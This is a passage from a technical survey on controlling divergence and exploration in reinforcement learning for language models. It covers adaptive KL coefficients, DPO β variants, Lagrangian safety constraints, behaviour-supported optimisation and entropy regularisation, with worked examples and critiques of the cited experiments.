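The controller can also overshoot. Each error multiplies β, so β depends on the whole history of errors and not just the latest one. If the divergence stays at least 20% above the target for 100 steps, β grows to 7.2 times its starting value, and it stops rising only when the divergence is back at the target. Undoing the increase takes about another 100 steps, during which the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the reference. (Raising β while a limit is exceeded and lowering it when there is slack is also how a Lagrange multiplier works.)

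In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report a failure that may have come from this. They trained a 125-million-parameter model using PPO with this adaptive KL controller, starting from β = 0.05, and the reward began to drop midway through training. PPO with no KL penalty reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence. They attribute the drop to the policy moving so far from the reference that the penalty dominated the reward.

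The ablation used one random seed and had no run with a fixed β, so it can't show whether the controller or the penalty itself caused the drop. Zhu and colleagues also proposed a rival to PPO. In their other experiments, PPO was more stable on larger models.

### Prompts and responses

If a policy solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, the reference policy probably gives the correct response a low probability too. A KL penalty then discourages the response that training should reinforce. *APO* (Hong, Guo et al., 2025) relaxes the penalty on such responses.

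The first experiment compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that processes images and text. Without the penalty, accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, rose faster and was higher for most of the run, but later declined. With the penalty, accuracy rose slowly and steadily, and the model did better on general benchmarks.

Their method, asymmetric policy optimisation, tries to combine these benefits. For correct answers it multiplies β by

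$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)},$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong answers in the rollout set. The multiplier is 0.91 if one answer in eight is wrong, 0.74 if half are wrong and 0.29 if seven in eight are wrong. Wrong answers keep the full β. Hong and colleagues discard rollout sets in which every answer is correct.

GRPO already weakens the penalty on hard prompts because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For a correct answer, the two effects together reduce the effective coefficient to 0.37β when half of the answers are correct and to 0.10β when one in eight is correct.

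| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 64.1% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, fixed KL penalty | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO, difficulty-scaled KL penalty | 66.1% | 40.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on long wrong answers | 66.2% | 41.6% |

The scaled penalty beats the fixed one by 5.6 points on MathVista, a large gain for such a small change. The coefficient, averaged over the responses in a rollout set, never falls below about 0.86β. Relaxing the penalty slightly also worked better than removing it, even though removing it relaxes the penalty on correct answers more. One possible reason is that the penalty on wrong answers helps by keeping training from pushing their probabilities down too far.

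Chance is another possible reason. A simpler multiplier, $1-d$, relaxes the penalty more and reached 63.5% on MathVista, lower than GRPO with no penalty. Hong and colleagues compared the multipliers by the best score each reached on the test benchmark during training, apparently in a single run. They also did not try a smaller fixed β.

The full method raised scores on two general benchmarks, from 54.1% to 61.3% on MMStar and from 47.6% to 48.9% on MMMU. The ablation table covers only the two mathematics benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the adaptive coefficient.

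Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, scale the penalty in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to find the part of a screenshot that an instruction refers to, such as a button. A response earns up to 1 point for its format and 1 for picking a location inside the right element, and they multiply β by half its total reward. Like Zheng and colleagues, they penalise high-reward responses more strongly because they expect over-optimisation there.

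Given eight well-formatted responses, one of them correct, the first method relaxes the KL penalty on the correct response and the second relaxes it on the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues' rule gives the correct response a coefficient of 0.29β and the wrong ones β, while Kang and colleagues' rule gives the correct response β and the wrong ones 0.5β. Kang and colleagues' multiplier never exceeds 1, so it weakens the penalty on poor responses but doesn't strengthen it on good ones.

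| β | Scaled by reward | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

Scaling added 1.8 points at β = 0.0001, but that gain may be chance, because other small changes moved accuracy by more. The coefficient in the last row, one millionth, should behave almost exactly like no penalty, yet accuracy was 7.2 points lower than at β = 0. Kang and colleagues also found that sampling eight responses per prompt instead of six lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%. Lowering the fixed β alone raised accuracy from 83.4% to 85.6%, slightly more than scaling did.

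### Tokens

Sometimes a whole answer depends on a few tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with an 85-million-parameter model. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits and to write out each step, then trained it with reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Before reinforcement learning, the model added two eight-digit numbers correctly 48.8% of the time. It typically failed when copying the numbers from one step to the next. It treated an eight-digit number as a seven-digit one, left out a digit, and never recovered from the mistake. The model was also much less certain at these points than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens there critical tokens.

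A uniform penalty discourages change at critical tokens as much as anywhere else. Vassoyan and colleagues multiply each token's penalty by

$$c^k,\qquad c=1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the pre-trained model's prediction and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. The certainty $c$ is 1 if the model is sure of the next token and 0 if it considers every token equally likely. They set $k$ to 150 in the main experiment. A token with a certainty of 0.999 then keeps 86% of its penalty, one with 0.99 keeps 22%, and one with 0.87 keeps almost none.

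With this change, the model learned eight-digit addition better than with the standard penalty. Its probability of choosing the right critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. In a separate test with nine random seeds, values of $k$ from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, but with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and collapsed at 10,000, where the penalty nearly vanishes on any token the model is even slightly uncertain about. The model therefore seems to have needed some penalty on the tokens it already handled well.

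The method depends on the pre-trained model being uncertain where it is wrong. If the model is confidently wrong, the penalty stays strong and makes the mistake harder to correct. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tested the method only on addition.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, apply a similar idea to larger models that reason about text and images. They use the current policy's entropy instead of the pre-trained model's, and average it over several consecutive tokens because single-token entropy is often high for trivial reasons, such as a choice of punctuation. They multiply the KL coefficient by a factor below 1 where the average is unusually high.

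They also sort prompts into easy, medium and hard, and give each level its own target divergence and a controller similar to the one used by Ziegler and colleagues. The controllers measure divergence only outside the relaxed stretches, so exploration during those stretches doesn't raise the KL coefficient.

On four benchmarks of mathematics with images, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% with GRPO alone and 54.7% with adaptive KL coefficients added. A separate reward for suitable amounts of exploration raised GRPO's average to 55.2%, and adding the adaptive coefficients as well raised it to 55.7%. Chen and colleagues' formula for GRPO contains no KL term. If their baseline had none either, the gains of 1.3 and 0.5 points from the adaptive coefficients measure the value of having any KL penalty rather than the value of varying it.

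### Inside the reward or in a separate term

Chen and colleagues argue that a separate KL term, as in GRPO, gives less noisy updates than subtracting the penalty from the reward, as PPO usually does. Let $S$ be a response's reward before the penalty and $K$ its estimated divergence. If the penalty goes inside the reward, the return has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(S-\beta K)=\mathrm{Var}(S)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(K)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,K).$$

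Subtracting the mean over a set of $N$ responses multiplies the variance of the reward by $1-1/N$, whether or not the reward includes the KL penalty. If the reward and the divergence $K$ are uncorrelated, including the penalty in the reward always adds variance. Suppose half of the responses earn 1 and half earn 0, so the reward variance is 0.25. If $K$ has a standard deviation of 2 nats and β = 0.1, the penalty raises the variance to $0.25 + 0.1^2 \times 2^2 = 0.29$. Noisier advantages generally increase the variance of the gradient.

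But the result reverses if high-reward responses also have high divergence. With a correlation of 0.5 in the same example, the variance falls to 0.19. Chen and colleagues mention this exception but consider it narrow because they expect the covariance to be close to zero in practice.

It should become important as training approaches the optimum, at least when $K$ is the log-probability ratio that standard RLHF penalises. At the optimum, the reward minus this penalty is $\beta\log Z$, the term that cancels in DPO because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Including the penalty in the reward therefore removes all within-prompt variance in returns, while a separate penalty term leaves the variance in rewards unchanged. Chen and colleagues' assumption is more plausible when β is tiny and the policy drifts mostly in ways unrelated to correctness. Their calculation also omits the sampling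 noise in the separate term's gradient.

The separate KL term also helps methods that vary β by token. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a penalty inside the reward would spread over the whole response, whereas a separate term acts on the token where the policy has drifted.

### Preference pairs

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), β sets how far the policy must move to fit a preference. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is again the policy's shift towards that response. A probability of 73% requires $h$ = 10 at β = 0.1, but only $h$ = 2 at β = 0.5.

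*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie et al., 2024) found that the best β depends on the data. For Pythia-1.4B trained on human comparisons of dialogue responses, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. Replacing the rejected responses with text from another small model made the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart, and a higher β then helped. The paper concluded that β should be low for close pairs, which carry more information, and high for pairs with an obvious winner.

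They measure the gap by the margin $M=\beta_0h$, where $\beta_0$ is the usual coefficient. Their first formula gives every pair its own coefficient,

$$\beta_i=\beta_0\,[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)],$$

where $M_0$ is a running average of the margins and α is between 0 and 1. They warn that such individual coefficients can make training unstable. One reason may be that the formula can produce a negative coefficient. At α = 0.5, this happens when a pair's margin is more than 2 below average, and the loss then rewards the policy for favouring the rejected response.

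The adopted method replaces $M_i$ with the mean margin of the batch. Suppose α = 0.5, the running average is 1, and a batch contains two pairs with margins of 0 and 4. The first formula would give the pairs coefficients of $0.5\beta_0$ and $2.5\beta_0$, but the adopted method gives both $1.5\beta_0$.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) criticises β-DPO for not adapting β to individual pairs. This description is correct, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes β-DPO as adjusting β by batch. But Wu and colleagues chose to adjust β by batch to keep training stable.

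Averaging margins over a batch may leave β changing very little. If margins have a standard deviation of 1, the mean margin of 64 random pairs (the batch size in Wu and colleagues' first experiments) has a standard deviation of 0.125. At α = 0.5, β would then typically vary by about 6%. Some of the method's benefit may instead come from its other component, which filters out pairs with unusually high or low margins.

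Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, chooses β for each pair by estimating how a slightly different β would have changed the policy. No extra training is necessary, because the formula for the optimal policy implies

$$\log\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}=\lambda\log\pi^*_\beta+(1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\text{constant}.$$

If λ is slightly above 1, the formula extrapolates from the reference to slightly beyond the current policy, which approximates training with a lower β. A λ slightly below 1 approximates a higher β. Lee and colleagues apply the formula token by token, as an approximation. If lowering β would separate the preferred response more clearly from the rejected one, they use the lower value for that pair. If raising it would, they use the higher value, and otherwise they leave β unchanged. They average the chosen values to set the starting β for the next batch.

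For whole responses, the formula reduces this test to the sign of $h$. β goes down if the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference does, and up if the policy favours it less. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that pairs given a higher β have smaller margins on average. β-DPO instead raises β when margins are large.

Both rules can be justified because β also affects how strongly a pair influences training. The loss pushes $h$ up with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. At $h$ = 0, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the push, from 0.05 to 0.10. At $h$ = 20, the same change reduces the push from 0.012 to 0.004. Raising β therefore strengthens training on pairs the policy does not yet clearly separate, as Lee and colleagues intend, and weakens it on pairs the policy already separates well, as Wu and colleagues intend.

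The table compares the methods on Llama-3-Instruct (8B). AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge chatbot responses, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. TR-DPO, from Gorbatovski and colleagues, keeps β fixed but updates the reference policy during training, either by copying the current policy at intervals or by gradually blending it into the reference.

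| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, copying | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, blending | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

ε-DPO leads on two of the three measures, and TR-DPO has the best plain win rate. Lee and colleagues took the results for β-DPO and TR-DPO from the original papers, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. In their own experiments with Gemma-2-2B, TR-DPO drifted further from the original reference and did not match ε-DPO's performance at the same divergence.

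### Moving the reference

Updating the reference can also restart a reinforcement learning run that has stalled. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the gradient of the KL penalty grows until it cancels the gradient of the reward, and the policy stops improving. Copying the current policy into the reference sets both the divergence and its gradient to zero.

Each reset also permits more drift from the original model. If training reaches the optimum before the reset and again after it, the two policies are

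$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

If each round's trained policy becomes the reference for the next, two rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as one round with β/2 and the original reference. After $k$ rounds, the equivalent coefficient is β/k. For Gaussian rewards, the total divergence from the original reference then grows with the square of $k$. If each round adds 0.125 nats measured from its own reference, the policy is 0.5 nats from the original after two rounds and 8 nats after eight. A trainer who looks only at the current KL penalty will miss this growth.

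Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reset the reference policy while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours, using verifiable rewards for mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They report that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, which made the updates smaller. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, they replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current policy and reset the optimiser state.

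It is surprising that the KL term could dominate when β was only 0.0001, but the way the divergence is estimated may explain it. The estimate for each token is $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.0001, then $u$ is 9,000 and the estimate is about 8,990. Multiplying by β gives 0.9, about the size of an ordinary GRPO advantage, so a few such tokens could strongly affect an update.

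The training consisted of eight successive runs. When Liu, Diao and colleagues extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve in the second run, which used the same settings. Over all eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, where the original model had often lost points for formatting its answers incorrectly.

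Only the second run isolates a reset from other changes. Later runs also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to end properly, temporarily doubled the number of responses per prompt and allowed longer responses. Even the second run replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser at the same time, so either change could have restored progress. The validation set also included parts of the final benchmarks, so resetting whenever validation scores fell may have made the reported gains somewhat larger than they would be on new problems.

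## Constraints on how far the policy may explore

With a KL penalty, the developer chooses a coefficient that influences how far the policy moves from the reference model during training. A constraint lets the developer set a limit directly, and training finds the coefficient needed to meet it. The limit can apply to divergence, harm, the reward itself, the kinds of text the policy writes, or the policy's randomness.

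### From a penalty to a constraint

Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's mean reward, $C(\pi)$ the quantity to be limited and $d$ the limit. The problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le d$. The usual method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\mu\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The policy takes steps to raise this expression, and the Lagrange multiplier μ takes steps to lower it. The derivative with respect to μ is minus the violation, so with a step size α the update is

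$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

If $C$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, μ plays the same role as β. The table shows three updates calculated from invented measurements, with a limit of 6 nats, a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.10. The last column shows the results of the adaptive KL controller of Ziegler and colleagues for the same measurements.

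| Measured divergence (nats) | Violation | μ after the update | Controller's β after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.1020 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.1037 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.1020 |

Both coefficients rise when the divergence is above 6 nats and fall when it is below. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that the controller's β therefore moves like a Lagrange multiplier. The difference is that the controller multiplies β instead of adding to it, so β can become tiny but never reaches zero.

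A KL constraint leads to the same optimal policies as a fixed KL penalty, because once the constraint's multiplier μ converges, the best policy is the one that a penalty with β = μ would give. The only difference is that the developer chooses a limit in nats instead of a value for β. That limit still offers little protection when a few responses have hugely inflated scores.

### Limits on harm and on a group's losses

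In Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, developers train a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harmfulness. They then train the policy to maximise reward minus the usual KL penalty while keeping its average cost within a limit.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost even if a few of its responses are extremely harmful. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the mean is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Later methods tighten the condition. For example, HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

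The limit can also protect people. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise the reward of a target population while requiring a minimum mean reward for a protected group. For any given μ, the best policy has a familiar form:

$$\pi_\mu(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\mu\,r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_1$ is the target population's reward and $r_2$ the protected group's. The task then reduces to a search over one number, μ, and the function to be minimised is convex, so the search can't get stuck. In practice, an exact calculation is feasible only if the set of candidate responses is small.

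Someone has to choose the minimum, and because human comparisons don't determine the zero point of $r_2$, adding an arbitrary constant to $r_2$ can make a policy that violates the constraint appear to satisfy it. Latham and Moharrami note that requiring a minimum *improvement* over the reference policy avoids this problem, though this guarantees the group something different. Their guarantee also covers only the average over a known set of prompts, so it may not hold for any single prompt or response, or for a different mix of prompts.

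### Training only as far as a reward can be trusted

Moskovitz and colleagues put the limit on the reward. Systems often add up scores from several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality, and each model may stop tracking true quality at a different score. Moskovitz and colleagues call that score the model's proxy point, and they train the policy to reach it without exceeding it.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations, using two rewards. The first was METEOR, which measures word overlap with the line a person actually wrote. The second was 1 if a classifier assigned the two lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They defined "true" quality as the average of six automatic measures of wording and variety, rather than using human ratings. They chose these measures because optimising either reward eventually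 made them worse, so the experiment shows how to handle over-optimisation but not how common it is.

To find the proxy points, they first trained policies on one reward at a time with no KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. They plotted quality against both rewards together, fitted a surface to the points and took its peak, ignoring regions with little data. The peak was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the peaks of the separate curves.

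The most successful version, ξ-PPO, swaps the usual roles of reward and divergence:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_i(\pi)=t_i\ \text{ for each reward } i,$$

where $t_i$ is the proxy point. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can be negative. If the intent score is 0.40, its multiplier rises and the policy trains to increase the score. If the score overshoots to 0.52, the multiplier falls and can eventually push the score down. The policy explores as far as it must to reach the targets, after which the objective draws it back towards the reference.

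Over five random seeds, ξ-PPO and a variant that only required each reward to be *at least* its proxy point achieved the highest quality. Ordinary PPO had ten preliminary runs for choosing its reward weights, the same number that the constrained methods needed for finding the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

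The targets have to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, while setting them 10% too high led the policy to over-optimise the rewards. Targets taken from the separate curves also did worse than those from the joint surface.

Finding such targets requires a gold standard, a trusted measure of quality available during training. With human raters this would be expensive. The ten preliminary runs and the final one also add up to about 1.4 million training steps. To reduce the number of steps, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the targets within a single run of 256,000 steps. A hill-climbing algorithm chose a pair of targets, the policy trained until it reached them, and the measured quality determined the next pair. This worked well, but few pairs of targets were achievable, so the initial guesses may already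 have been close. Some searches also got stuck at a local optimum. The method still needs the gold standard, though less often.

### Why multipliers oscillate

Of the versions that Moskovitz and colleagues tested, the one that maximised the rewards while capping them at their proxy points did worst. In an example run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely. The standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies and multipliers over training approaches the solution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical, so the final policy is what matters.

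An example from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, makes the cause easy to see. There is one prompt with two responses. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, but a safety constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already uses it 30% of the time, and β = 0.05. From the formula for $\pi_\mu$, the odds of the first response are

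$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\;e^{(1-\mu)/0.05}.$$

The constraint holds exactly at μ = 1, where the best policy uses the first response 30% of the time. At μ = 0.9 it uses that response 76% of the time, and at μ = 1.1 only 5%, so a small error in μ causes a large error in the policy. μ keeps rising while the policy uses the first response more than 30% of the time, and is already too high when the rate comes back down to 30%. The rate then drops below 30%, and the cycle repeats in the other direction.

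In the simplest case of this game, the payoff is $xy$, and one player adjusts $x$ to raise the payoff while the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. The players slowly spiral away from the solution, however small the steps.

Li and colleagues' remedy is optimistic primal-dual optimisation, which updates the multiplier μ using a forecast of its gradient. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, the forecast is $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which is what the next gradient would be if the latest change repeated. Suppose the violation has fallen from 3 to 1. The ordinary update still raises μ in proportion to 1, whereas the optimistic one uses 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and starts lowering μ before the policy overshoots.

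With such forecasts for both the policy and the multipliers, the final policy itself provably converges, and its distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin and that each update solves its subproblem exactly. Under further assumptions, a neural network policy ends up within a bounded distance of the solution, and the bound depends on the errors in each update.

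On the two-response problem, the optimistic method converged and the ordinary one did not. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and the optimistic version finished with better scores for both helpfulness and safety. They had chosen large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings better, not that the ordinary method fails at good ones. The language-model experiment also used forecasts only for the multiplier and trained the policy with standard PPO, so the theorem does not fully apply to it.

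*Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids the problem by using a fixed coefficient instead of an adaptive multiplier. It subtracts this coefficient times $\max(C-d,\,0)$, so the penalty is zero whenever the policy is within the limit. In the two-response problem, any coefficient above 1 would make 30% the best choice, and setting it higher than necessary doesn't change the optimum. But the gradient jumps each time the policy crosses the limit, and large steps could still make the policy oscillate around it.

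### Staying where the reward model has data

A KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference, but the reward model may be reliable on some text far from the reference and unreliable on some text nearby. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to limit the policy directly to the region that the reward model's training data cover.

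A reward model starts as a language model whose next-token predictor is replaced with a layer that outputs a single score. To identify text that the preference data doesn't support, Dai and colleagues keep the predictor as well and train it on the responses in that data. They call a token unsupported if the predictor gives it a probability below 0.0001 in its context, and a response unsupported if it contains any such token.

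The reward model was less reliable on unsupported responses. During ordinary PPO training, its choices between new responses and the initial model's were checked against those of a stronger "gold" model. In three runs with different random seeds, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses were supported and on 58% to 62% when they were not. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

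Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, changes what PPO's critic learns. The critic's target becomes

$$V(\text{text up to and including token } a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } a \text{ is supported,}\\ -15 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsupported.}\end{cases}$$

The value −15 is lower than any return the policy could actually get. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 2 before the next token. A good supported token might raise this to 2.3, an advantage of 0.3. An unsupported token lowers it to −15, an advantage of about −17 in the simplest estimate. The policy therefore quickly learns to avoid that token, whatever score the finished response might have earned.

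Supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy stays inside the supported region. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best one in that region. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to every departure from the reference, including those the reward model can score accurately. The policy therefore explores more widely inside the region than it would under a KL penalty, and explores almost nowhere outside it. The preference data determine the boundary, and the developer chooses only the probability threshold. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 all worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement.

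In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons in place of human judges. Dai and colleagues trained reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels and used each to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The new method reached the highest gold reward at all three sizes. The alternatives included PPO with and without a KL penalty and two ways of combining four reward models. Most of them eventually lost gold reward while their measured reward kept rising. The new method also kept improving at divergences where PPO with a KL penalty had begun to over-optimise.

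One of the alternatives was a version of ξ-PPO that Dai and colleagues altered. ξ-PPO was designed to balance several rewards, but they used a single reward model, which removes that problem. They also replaced the smooth function that keeps each multiplier between −1 and 1 with a simple cut-off, because their large batches allowed few updates and the smooth version reacted too slowly. They set the target to the lowest proxy point found in several trial runs.

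This version held the measured reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing and response length varied unpredictably. The alterations may have contributed to this instability. The drift in gold reward is a more basic objection, because policies with the same reward model score can differ greatly in quality, so holding the score at a target doesn't ensure a good policy.

Another test used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model, and used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset. The table shows the win rate against the initial model at two points in training.

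| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behaviour-supported policy optimisation | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 252 prompts, which would give each percentage a standard error of about 3 points. If so, only the last row is clearly different from 50%. The test did not include ξ-PPO or PPO with a KL penalty, so the evidence against those two comes entirely from gold models.

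The method can't correct errors inside the supported region, where the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs. Dai and colleagues also warn that a prompt unlike anything in the preference data may have no supported response. This could matter for small groups in the data. If few comparisons concern a dialect or a technical field, the right words may fall below the threshold, and the policy would learn to avoid them.

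### A floor under randomness

When rewards are verifiable, there is less need to guard against a faulty reward, and the policy often explores too little. It settles early on a few ways of solving problems and stops trying others, and its entropy falls sharply. A common remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but a small bonus has little effect and a large one can make the policy ramble.

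Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on easy and hard mathematics problems. A larger entropy bonus improved accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones, until both collapsed at a coefficient of 0.1. Their method, adaptive entropy regularisation, therefore adjusts the bonus.

The first is an entropy target for the whole policy, set at 40% of its initial entropy. A fixed number would be harder to reuse because initial entropy depends on the model, the data and the sampling temperature. The coefficient μ on the entropy bonus rises by a fixed amount when entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it, but never goes below zero. This is the same multiplier update as before, except that it uses only the direction of the violation, not its size. Since the bonus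 can't become a penalty, the target acts as a floor on entropy.

The second adjustment depends on difficulty. If $g$ is the share of correct answers in the rollout set, the coefficient for that question is

$$\mu\,\frac{\max(0,\;0.2-g)}{0.2}.$$

With eight responses per question, the coefficient is μ if all eight are wrong, 0.375μ if one is right, and zero if two or more are right.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Mean accuracy on four mathematics tests |
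|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| With a fixed entropy bonus | 48.8% |
| With difficulty-based coefficients only | 53.7% |
| With the entropy target only | 53.5% |
| With both | 55.4% |

Either part alone provides most of the gain. The full method beat the best competing method, another technique for preventing entropy collapse, by only 0.4 points here and 1.0 point on the 4-billion-parameter model.

The new method also widened exploration. The model's chance of giving at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 66.6% before training, 66.0% after ordinary GRPO and 76.0% with the new method. Ordinary GRPO made single answers more accurate but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve.

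Zhang and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy, 55.8%, when they applied the entropy bonus only to questions for which the policy had sampled no correct answer. GRPO has no reward signal on those questions, so the bonus encourages exploration where the reward gives no direction. This would be riskier with a learned reward model, because the prompts with low scores may be the ones it scores least accurately, and a more random policy would produce more responses that it scores wrongly.

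### Clipping as a limit on each step

An analysis from June 2026 interprets PPO's clipping as a KL penalty on each sample, and a short calculation shows the connection. If ρ is again the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one, then $\rho-1-\log\rho$ is a one-sample estimate of the divergence between the old policy and the new. Subtracting it with a coefficient $c$ gives the objective

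$$\rho A-c\,(\rho-1-\log\rho),$$

which stops pushing when $A=c\,(1-1/\rho)$. For a positive advantage, this happens at ρ = 1.2, the usual clipping limit, if $c=6A$. For a negative advantage, it happens at ρ = 0.8 if $c=4|A|$.

Clipping stops the policy at the same point as a penalty proportional to the advantage would. A fixed penalty would let tokens with larger advantages move further. At $c=6$, a token with an advantage of 1 would stop at ρ = 1.2, and one with an advantage of 2 would stop at 1.5. Clipping matches the proportional penalty only at the stopping point. It applies no penalty before that point, and past it, it removes the incentive to move further but doesn't pull the policy back.

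The same clipping limit applies to every token, but it allows much smaller changes to the distribution for rare tokens than for common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2%, which changes the distribution by about 0.0002 nats if the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, a change of about 0.18 nats. Clipping therefore restricts exploration most when a rare token should become common. DAPO, the GRPO variant described earlier, raises the upper limit to reduce this effect, typically from 1.2 to 1.28.

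Clipping also applies only to tokens the policy sampled. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the probabilities of four possible tokens change from 85%, 0%, 15% and 0% to 82%, 6.4%, 7% and 4.6%. If the policy sampled the first token, its ratio is 0.96 and clipping does nothing, although entropy has risen by 58%.

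Su and colleagues' rule, entropy ratio clipping, discards a token's gradient if the entropy at that position has changed by more than 5% in either direction since the policy generated the response. They deliberately chose a tight band, based on the changes they observed in training. The rule discarded the gradients of about 20% of tokens, whereas ordinary clipping affected 0.02%.

Adding the method to DAPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 55.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3% to 66.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy and gradient size fluctuated less during training. The method also scored higher than several settings of a KL penalty and of an entropy bonus on two of the benchmarks.

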